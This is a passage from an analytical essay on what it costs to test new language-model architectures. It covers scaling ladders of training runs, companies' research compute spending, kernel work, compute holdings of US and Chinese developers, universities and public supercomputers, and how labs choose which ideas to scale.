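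Developers deal with this by testing a design in a series of increasingly large runs. They do most of the tuning and repetition in the smallest runs, which are cheap, and fit scaling curves to the results to predict the loss at the next size up. If the larger run comes close to the prediction and trains stably, they move up another size. If it doesn't, they look for the cause or drop the design. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry often call the preparatory runs before a large training run "derisking runs".

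The table prices an illustrative ladder for one new design and one baseline, using the H800 at $2 an hour.

| Operations per run | Runs of each design | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 35 | 70 | $16,000 |
| 10^21 | 20 | 40 | $90,000 |
| 10^22 | 10 | 20 | $450,000 |
| 10^23 | 4 | 8 | $1.8 million |
| 10^24 | 2 | 4 | $9 million |
| 10^25 | 1 | 2 | $45 million |

The whole ladder costs about $56 million, two and a half times the price of a single run at 10^25, and the last two runs account for 80% of it. A group that stops at 10^23 pays about $2.4 million. At the October H100 price of $2.74, the full ladder would cost about $77 million. The top rung has only one run of each design, so the developer can't measure noise at that size and has to assume that the noise floor measured on the lower rungs still holds.

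A company that has recently trained a transformer at 10^25 operations can reuse it as the baseline and save half the cost, if it trains the new design on the same data. A newcomer has to pay for both training runs. Comparing task scores also requires paying to post-train both models. If the reinforcement learning took a tenth as many operations as pretraining, at a utilization of 0.10, it would add about 25% to the cost of each model.

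The lower rungs are affordable, as Ant Group's study of mixture-of-experts models shows. Even if each of 300 runs had used the study's maximum budget of 3 × 10^20 operations, the compute would have cost about $200,000. The final pair of models, which tested the prediction, adds roughly $94,000. But the effect in that study reached sevenfold, and the tests in this ladder have to detect much smaller ones.

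### What companies spend around the final run

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much AI companies spend on compute beyond the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they made up 22.6% and 12.3%.

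The OpenAI figure depends on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. This assumption doesn't matter much, since the share would be 8% with three years and 12% with no spreading. The estimated cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, though the extremes are unlikely to all occur together.

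MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending in documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because companies spend the money months before a release. They then ran the cost formula 50,000 times with random values for utilization and price, using the same pair of values for all models in each run, to see how much the results varied.

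The error bars are wide. A single video model, Hailuo 02, cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval). Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). The 12.2% figure is an underestimate, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the research behind them. Z.ai's research total covers fees paid to outside compute providers but not hardware the company owns.

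The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. That work includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research, and unreleased models. It also covers ladders like the one above, whether or not the idea succeeded. Compute for this work can grow even when final runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's but that developing it probably took more in total, since OpenAI's research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

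The three shares imply that a company spends between 4 and 10 dollars on research compute for every dollar of final training. At that ratio, a newcomer whose final run cost $22 million would spend between $100 million and $230 million in total. This overstates the price of testing one architecture, since the companies' totals also include research on data, video and post-training. The $45 million top rung, however, understates the price for anyone who does not already know which design to test at that scale. Taking 20 candidates up to 10^22 operations on the illustrative ladder would cost about $5.5 million before the first large run.

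A company behind the frontier can avoid some of this by copying. Denain and Wu expected such companies to put a larger share of their compute into final runs, because they can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If no leading company has adopted a new architecture, there is no result to copy, and whoever tests it has to pay for the exploration.

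### Code and people

The transformer runs fast partly because engineers have spent years writing low-level code for it. A kernel, a routine written for one operation on one type of chip, can greatly affect utilization. FlashAttention, a 2022 kernel, computes exactly the same result as standard attention but moves less data to and from slow memory. A new architecture starts without such kernels, and a simple implementation may run so slowly that the design looks worse than it is.

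Suppose, for illustration, that simple code reaches a utilization of 0.10 and a good kernel reaches 0.25, and that writing the kernel takes five engineers half a year at $400,000 a year each, or $1 million in total. The kernel would save about $3,400 on a run of 10^21 operations and $3.4 million on a run of 10^24. It would pay for itself once the new design's runs add up to about 3 × 10^23 operations. Small groups can reasonably skip writing such a kernel, but then they can't measure running costs fairly.

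Inference software, which runs the finished model for users, needs similar work. Existing programs manage memory and group users' requests around the transformer's stored keys and values. State-space and hybrid models need different memory management. Reinforcement learning also uses this software to generate the model's attempts, so a design without fast inference code is expensive to post-train as well as to serve.

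Company accounts give a rough idea of total staff costs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, or 34 cents on staff per dollar of research compute. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year, or 39 cents per dollar. Anthropic's 2025 figure is at most 71 cents, because Epoch AI could not separate its staff costs from other expenses. These totals include salespeople and managers, so they don't show how much of the money goes into kernels, but they do show that a budget covering only chip-hours is too small.

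### Inventing a design and showing that it works

Many useful ideas, however, took very little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including side experiments. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap that limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

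Eight of the 36 change the architecture. The last column below prices Barnett's totals with the H800 at $2 an hour.

| Innovation | What it changes | Date | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The whole design | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $90 |
| RMSNorm | A cheaper way to keep numbers in range between layers | Oct 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | $310 |
| SwiGLU | The function inside the feed-forward network | Feb 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | $1,250 |
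| Rotary position embedding | How attention takes account of word order | Feb 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | $220 |
| Grouped-query attention | Several queries share one set of keys and values | May 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | $4,300 |
| Higher rotary base frequency | Adapts rotary embedding to longer inputs | Sept 2023 | 1.0 × 10^22 | $23,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Many small experts in place of a few large ones | Jan 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
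| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses stored keys and values | May 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $350,000 |

The transformer's original experiments would cost about as much as a restaurant meal today. In 2017 they were a substantial project, run on one machine with eight chips. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, Barnett found that total compute has since grown 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median such innovation will take about 10^24 operations and around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

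The "about half" result applies less well to architectures than to the whole list. Of the 36 innovations, 18 used under 10^21 operations, but 11 of those are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and only four are architectural changes, the latest from 2021. Researchers can check a faster method with a few passes through a model because the output can't change, which takes many chips at once but hardly any training. A new architecture changes what the model computes, so researchers have to train it to learn whether it is any good.

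Barnett's totals also cover only the first paper on each idea. They leave out unreported failed experiments and the earlier work that each idea built on, and Barnett notes that validation at scale may often need much more compute than the original research. Barnett also points out an opposite bias, since researchers with less compute would probably have found more efficient ways to reach the same ideas. The missing validation matters most for architectures. Every design is on the list because Meta or DeepSeek put it into a very large model, so the list contains none that looked good in a $300 experiment and failed at 10^24 operations.

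Rotary position embedding shows how far apart the two costs can be. Its inventors' experiments come to about $220 at the formula's price, while Llama 3.1 405B, which uses it, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. That run showed that a very large model can work with rotary embeddings, but not whether another method would have done better at that size, because Meta did not train a second 405-billion-parameter model without them. Training a matched model with another method would have roughly doubled the cost.

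A cap of eight H100s would limit validation far more than invention. At a utilization of 0.25, eight chips deliver about 6 × 10^22 operations a year. At that rate, repeating the original transformer experiments would take a few hours, the experiments behind multi-head latent attention would take two and a half years, and a single run of 10^24 operations would take 16 years.

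## Who has the compute

A training run of 10^24 operations would take eight H100s 16 years. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done it in about 40 minutes if all of them had been used to train one model. Nobody trains that way, but the ratio roughly shows how unequal the holdings are.

Which organisations have the most compute depends on whether one counts the chips they own, the chips they rent, or the chips their researchers can use for experiments. Google owns the most chips but rents out a large part of them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few but use more than almost anyone else. Every large AI company uses many of its chips to serve customers rather than to run experiments.

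Estimates of these holdings use the H100-equivalent as a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory, software or the links between chips, all of which matter for training.

### Owners and tenants

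Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so probably about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, and Meta about a tenth.

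Not all the chips a company owns are available for research on language models. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include other AI companies. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the rest with products such as search and advertising. Meta has no cloud business, but it uses large transformers to choose posts and advertisements for its users. By outside estimates, these systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025.

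Anthropic, by contrast, relies heavily on rented compute. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). In spring 2026 it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2.

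Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates, updated in September 2026, of the compute that the five largest developers use. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
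| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is among the more reliable ones because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips, and the intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more.

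The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the compute in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's compute, as Epoch AI said in May, but this is not certain.

### What the largest developers can spend on research

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products, according to Epoch AI. Half of its year-end total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At 25% utilization, that much compute could perform 10^25 operations in 13 hours. Training a new design and a matched baseline at that size would use about 0.3% of a year's research capacity. OpenAI could run such a test many times, although its researchers have to compete for chips with teams working on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other projects.

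Its capacity also grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Anthropic's securities filings give the best recent figures for any of the five. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

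At the H800 price of about $22 million per run, $9.9 billion would buy around 450 runs of 10^25 operations. If Anthropic gives half of its compute to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, half of the quarter's bill would buy more than 200. The actual numbers would be lower because Anthropic pays a premium for some of its chips. The bill included $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Spending has therefore probably grown faster than the number of chips.

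Anthropic wants to replace the expensive part of its compute with long-term capacity of its own, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Its spending commitments total about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. A small laboratory that tries to rent a few thousand chips for two months does so in the same short-term market where Anthropic has been willing to pay high prices.

### Chinese developers and open-model companies

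Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much compute individual Chinese developers use, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk tries to include both in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

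| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are still rough. The estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case. If 2.8 million is about right, all of China has roughly as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic together had at the end of 2025.

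Not all of Chinese companies' compute is good for training. Nearly half of what they bought legally consists of H20s, a chip Nvidia made for China that has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it runs finished models well but is slow at training new ones. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips abroad, because of the delay in communicating with them, but that argument looks weak. During training, chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange data with one another rather than with Beijing, so the distance hardly matters once the training text is in place. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

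DeepSeek, one of the most influential Chinese laboratories, has surprisingly little compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in July 2026, and a transcript leaked. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that DeepSeek has 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips and is competing with the United States using a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI's estimated total is 87 times as large as DeepSeek's. Liang blamed China's lag of six to 18 months mainly on a shortage of compute, not talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

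Liang also mentioned roughly 16,000 Huawei chips and called them equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked this ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for running models. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten of the Huawei chips, so the 16,000 would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s in an architecture test.

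Even so, 20,000 H100s working together would deliver 10^25 operations in about 23 days, and a matched pair of runs would take about 47. DeepSeek could run the top rung of the illustrative ladder, but it would have to stop nearly everything else in the meantime. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of a model programme's compute, which is consistent with the company accounts Epoch AI examined.

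Two other Chinese models show that a developer no longer has to be among the five largest to do a run of this size. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, using more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so Cunningham estimates that training took about 10^25 operations and perhaps 33 days. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips, and the model performs worse than the leading systems.

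Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has not published how much compute it used to train Kimi K3. Cunningham estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming Kimi K3 was trained on the same amount of text as LongCat. That would cost around $54 million on H800s, a small part of the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in its latest funding round.

Income limits what China's six leading AI firms can spend on experiments. They earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Z.ai's research compute cost $183 million in the first half of 2025. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every two days in the third quarter of 2026, although its figure includes the cost of serving customers.

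### University groups

The best-known survey of academic compute, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024), covered 50 researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use them for weeks. Only 10% could use H100s, then the newest type of GPU, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud.

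Some obstacles were unrelated to the number of chips. Respondents described waiting two or three days for a machine, and longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of the respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, so a researcher there couldn't combine four idle eight-GPU machines for a 32-GPU run.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it may not represent universities in general. But Lee and colleagues surveyed 312 people in natural language processing about compute in 2023 and found dissatisfaction similar to what Khandelwal and colleagues found a year later. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) examined published research instead of opinions. It found that as the gap in compute between industry and universities widened, purely academic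 teams produced a shrinking share of compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed how long academic hardware takes to train known models, to correct an overly pessimistic view of what it can do. With the right software settings, four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, could train the one-billion-parameter transformer Pythia-1B in 18 days, compared with 41 days on default settings. Eight A100s would need 35 days for a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer and 77 days for a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

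They also timed Mamba, a state-space model. A version with 2.8 billion parameters needed 67 days on the same eight chips, almost twice as long as the transformer of that size. Each model followed its own published training recipe, so the difference can't be attributed to the architecture alone. A university group that wanted to compare the two would need the machine for more than three months to train each model once, not counting repeated seeds or a search for a recipe.

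Suppose a well-equipped researcher in that survey has eight A100s for three weeks. At a utilization of 0.25, the chips deliver about 10^21 operations. Training one model with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount at which the invented designs A and B tie, would take the same eight chips eight months.

Some universities have since built much larger clusters. In 2024, the University of Texas at Austin announced one with 600 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in about 78 days if a single project used all of it. A university without such a cluster could rent GPUs, but few computer science research grants would cover the $1.3 million a year that 64 H100s would cost.

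### Public machines

Governments have built machines far larger than any university's own. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, whose processors match the H100 in peak speed. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, has about 10,750 GH200s, and JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000. JUPITER is part of a network of machines that the European Union funds through an agency called EuroHPC.

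The table shows how long several holders would take to complete one run of 10^25 operations if they used all their chips at 25% utilization.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Research half of OpenAI's compute | 870,000 | 13 hours |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 days |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 23 days |
| Alps | 10,750 | 44 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 86 days |
| Texas university cluster | 600 | 2 years |
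| Eight A100s | 2.5 | 510 years |

JUPITER is therefore in the same class as DeepSeek's reported holdings, but DeepSeek's chips serve one company, while AI researchers share JUPITER with climate scientists, physicists and biologists. An architecture test depends on the share of the compute that one project can get.

In 2024, EuroHPC held a competition and awarded four European start-ups two million GPU-hours each on its older machines. On A100-class chips, each award comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, or a seventeenth of a 10^25-operation run. EuroHPC's fast route for small companies offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, while the 10^25-operation run takes about 11 million hours on H100s, over 200 times as many.

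Switzerland has made the most generous allocation to a single project. Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of the chips in Alps. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is close to 10^25. A country can therefore train one model at that scale on a public machine if it gives the project more than a third of the machine for around two months. Training a matched baseline would require the same allocation again, for a model that nobody intends to use.

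Isambard-AI could not easily do the same. A project that held a tenth of its chips for six months would get about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is still useful for architecture research, because it would cover two matched pairs of runs at 5 × 10^23 operations per run, or about 100 runs at 2 × 10^22.

The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a National Science Foundation pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing public supercomputers, along with cloud services and software that companies donate. It spreads a modest amount of compute over hundreds of projects. That is enough for groups that need their first few hundred GPU-hours, but not for a training run of 10^25 operations. For a larger effort, the foundation chose a single recipient, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In 2025 the foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77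 million for the institute to build open models over five years.

### The proposal for a research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued in July 2026 that this isn't enough. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a "research commons" that would bring researchers from many institutions together and give them frontier-scale compute, access to leading models, and engineering support. Public money, philanthropy and companies would pay for it. Konwinski attended a meeting called Open Frontier with researchers from universities and companies, where the participants resolved to create the commons.

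The argument is mostly about power. Konwinski compares AI with the internet, whose early designers kept its basic protocols open when telecommunications companies had reasons to close them, and worries that a few private companies now decide which research paths are permissible. Konwinski also concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but thinks this relative scarcity could lead to "breakthrough architectures" and other research that the laboratories might overlook.

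Barnett's list of innovations that took little compute gives that claim some support, but scarcity doesn't help with validation, which is the part of the work universities can't do now. A commons that reserved a large block of chips for matched retraining would do something no public body does, while one that spread its chips evenly over hundreds of small projects would repeat what the American pilot already offers.

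Konwinski's essay gives no budget. As an illustration, 10,000 H100s on a one-year contract at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $206 million. They could train a matched pair at 10^25 operations in about 94 days, so the commons could test at most three or four architectures a year at that size, with no chips left for anything else. Anthropic spends about $206 million on compute and infrastructure every two days, but it would be a very large sum for academic computer science, more than the $152 million that the Allen Institute for AI is to receive over five years.

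### The compute outside the five largest developers

If the five largest developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, there should be plenty left for others to test new architectures. About 10 million H100-equivalents were operating outside the five at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay for installation. A matched pair of training runs at 10^25 operations needs 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, for 94 days.

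Most of those chips are already in use. According to Epoch AI, they are likely used by smaller language-model companies and services that run open models, and for recommender systems and models for images, video, biology and robotics. Their owners would lose income by lending them for an experiment. The share that anyone can rent is much smaller, and many providers had sold out by spring 2026.

A large training run also needs its chips in one place, with fast links between them, because every chip has to exchange results with the others at each step. Ten thousand chips spread across 200 data centres can run a finished model but are nearly useless for a large training run. Cunningham notes a similar problem in China, where developers can't easily combine chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other makers into one training cluster because they use different software and number formats. Developers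 can still use small batches of different chips for small experiments and save a large, uniform cluster for the main run.

For these reasons, the usable share is probably a small fraction of the 10 million, although nobody has measured it. The smaller runs in a ladder, up to about 10^22 operations, fit on a few dozen chips that don't have to be new, and a group with about $500,000 can find them. The outside pool does help with runs of this size, which are limited mainly by money and engineers.

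Training at 10^25 FLOP takes a contract for thousands of linked chips. In practice, that limits it to companies that already train large models and governments willing to clear a supercomputer of other work. Meituan's run suggests that more companies than the five developers can train at this scale. The cloud companies can too, since Microsoft and Amazon own huge fleets of chips and have AI divisions.

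The list is much shorter at 10^26. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Huawei's chips trained as efficiently as Nvidia's, which they don't, the whole site would need about four months for a matched pair of that size. Anthropic's rented Colossus 1 would need about a month.

The share of compute held outside the leading developers may shrink. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The amount left for everyone else would still grow for most of that time, so an outside group could run larger tests each year. If the world's total starts at 100 units, everyone else's compute would rise from 80 units to about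 220 after the first year. The leading developers' runs would probably grow faster than that, and a test of 10^25 operations would be a smaller and smaller fraction of a frontier run.

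## How owners of compute decide what to test

OpenAI's research compute would cover hundreds of matched tests each year at 10^25 operations per test, but the number of new architectures tested at that scale may be smaller. Each test competes with other projects for chips, and an idea usually has to do well in several smaller trials first. Companies therefore drop most ideas based on small runs, which are the least informative about performance at frontier scale.

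### From a proposal to the main model

Large developers publish little about how they choose what to test. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team, whose head, Ted Moskovitz, spoke at a 2026 conference. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team works out how to turn compute into smarter models and tries to reduce uncertainty before the company spends it.

Given the costs, a researcher probably starts by adding the idea to the company's standard training code and training a small model with up to 10^20 operations, which costs a few hundred dollars at most. If the loss is worse than the baseline's, the researcher normally moves on. If it is better, the idea probably goes on to larger runs, and somebody has to approve the chips for them. The idea can still be dropped because the gain shrinks with scale, training becomes unstable, or another project looks more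 promising at the time.

An idea that passes every stage of the ladder can still be left out of the main model. It has to work with every other change planned for that model, and their gains may overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The inference software has to support it, and it has to be ready when the training run starts or wait for the next one.

The table shows an invented example of this process, priced with the illustrative ladder. The costs cover only the new designs. Running one shared baseline at every size would add about $28 million.

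| Stage | Ideas tested | Runs of each idea | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | 200 | 35 | $1.6 million |
| 10^21 and 10^22 | 20 | 30 | $5.4 million |
| 10^23 and 10^24 | 4 | 6 | $21.6 million |
| 10^25 | 1 | 1 | $22.5 million |

Only four of the 200 ideas get a run above 10^22 operations. The company makes 98% of its decisions with the first $7 million, and it would almost certainly discard a design like B, which only wins in large runs. It could reserve some places in the larger runs for designs that lose at small scale but improve faster as compute increases. Each place at 10^23 and 10^24 would cost $5.4 million, and most of these designs would probably turn out to be worse at large scale too.

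### What a failed large run costs

The main training run is the riskiest place to try something new. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s takes about 47 days and costs roughly $225 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If it fails, the company loses the money and weeks of time, during which its customers may move to a competitor.

The risk a company should accept in trying a new design depends on how much compute the design could save. Suppose a design with a gain of g needs 1/g times as much compute as the old one to reach the same quality, but has a probability q of failing, in which case the company must train the old design after all. If the company notices the failure only at the end, the expected compute is 1/g + q, measured in runs of the old design. The new design is worth trying only if that sum is below one. The company should therefore accept a failure risk of up to 9% for a gain of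 1.1, 23% for a gain of 1.3, and 50% for a gain of 2. Most of the changes to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain, so companies can't accept much risk.

If the company can tell a quarter of the way through the run that a design with a gain of 1.3 has failed, the acceptable risk of failure rises from 23% to 55%. This is one reason developers compare the loss with the predicted curve throughout training. The calculation leaves out the value of time, and including it would lower the acceptable risk in every case.

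Changing a part of the transformer is less risky than replacing the whole architecture. A company that swaps one normalization method for another keeps its kernels, its inference software and most of what it knows about good training settings, but one that replaces attention throughout the model may have to redo all of these at once, and each can go wrong. If ten changes each have an independent 3% chance of causing trouble, the chance of at least one problem is 26%, and engineers then have to find out which change caused it. MiniMax took this kind of risk with efficient attention in a large model and later went back to full attention.

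Some partial changes to an architecture can be tested without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in 2025 by continuing to train an existing model. A state-space model can't easily start from a transformer's weights, so testing it fairly usually requires training from scratch.

The adopted ideas fit this account. Seven of the eight architectural innovations on Barnett's list alter one part of a transformer, and the eighth is the transformer itself. But Barnett drew the list from two transformer models, so it couldn't have included a successful replacement for the transformer. It shows which changes were easy to add, but gives little evidence of how good the alternatives would have been.

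### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described another bias in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of Hooker's main examples. Researchers had many of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the large parallel calculations that neural networks need. Progress sped up around 2012, after researchers began to train networks on graphics chips developed for video games.

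Today's chips are best suited to operations that use each number many times after fetching it from memory. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but it can move only about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second between its main memory and its processor. To run at full speed, it has to perform nearly 600 operations for every number it moves. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on about 50 million numbers, or about 2,700 operations per number, so the chip can run near full speed. A transformer consists mostly of such multiplications.

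Linear attention can run far below a chip's peak speed. In its simplest form, it processes the text one token at a time, updating a running summary of earlier keys and values. Updating each entry in the summary takes one multiplication and one addition, and the chip has to read the entry and write it back, so it does one operation for every number it moves. If the summaries don't fit in the chip's small fast memory, the processor spends almost all its time waiting for data and runs at less than 0.2% of its peak speed. A method that needs a thirtieth as many operations but runs at a hundredth of the speed takes more than three times as long.

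Better code can fix much of this. If the chip processes tokens in blocks of 64, it can calculate each block's combined update with a matrix multiplication and read and write the summary only once per block, which cuts that memory traffic 64-fold. Songlin Yang and colleagues used this approach in a 2023 kernel called FlashLinearAttention, which ran faster in their tests than a highly optimized kernel for full attention. Before that, someone who timed the two methods could reasonably have concluded that linear attention didn't provide the expected savings.

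Slow code can also make a design look worse at learning than it is. Suppose a new design and a transformer learn equally well per operation, but the new design's simple code reaches a utilization of 0.10 and the transformer's kernels reach 0.25. Given the same chip-hours, the new design trains with 2.5 times fewer operations. With design A's exponent of 0.10, its excess loss would be almost 10% higher, twice the handicap that B has at 10^20 operations. Researchers can avoid this error by matching operations instead of chip time, but the new design then needs 2.5 times as many chip-hours, which are hard to get approved on the upper rungs.

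Under Hooker's argument, speed on existing chips can still count toward a design's merit, since a company that has already ordered its chips for next year needs a model that runs well on them. The concern is that, over the longer term, chip designers improve the operations their customers use most, engineers write kernels for those operations, and alternatives look a little worse after each round. Hooker's account can't show that any particular rejected design would have won on different chips, because nobody has built those chips and trained the design on them.

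Researchers can also design for the chips they have. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, published in 2025, selects blocks of neighbouring tokens instead of individual tokens scattered through the text, because chips read neighbouring data faster. This makes the design practical, but the hardware also influenced which tokens the model could attend to.

### Whether scarcity leads to bolder designs

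Companies with less compute might be more willing to depart from the standard design, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mostly rejects the argument for this, which it lays out as follows. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies like MiniMax and Z.ai need efficiency more, so they have reason to try risky algorithms that could save a lot of compute. A company with a much larger training run loses more when a risky change fails, and may prefer a recipe it trusts.

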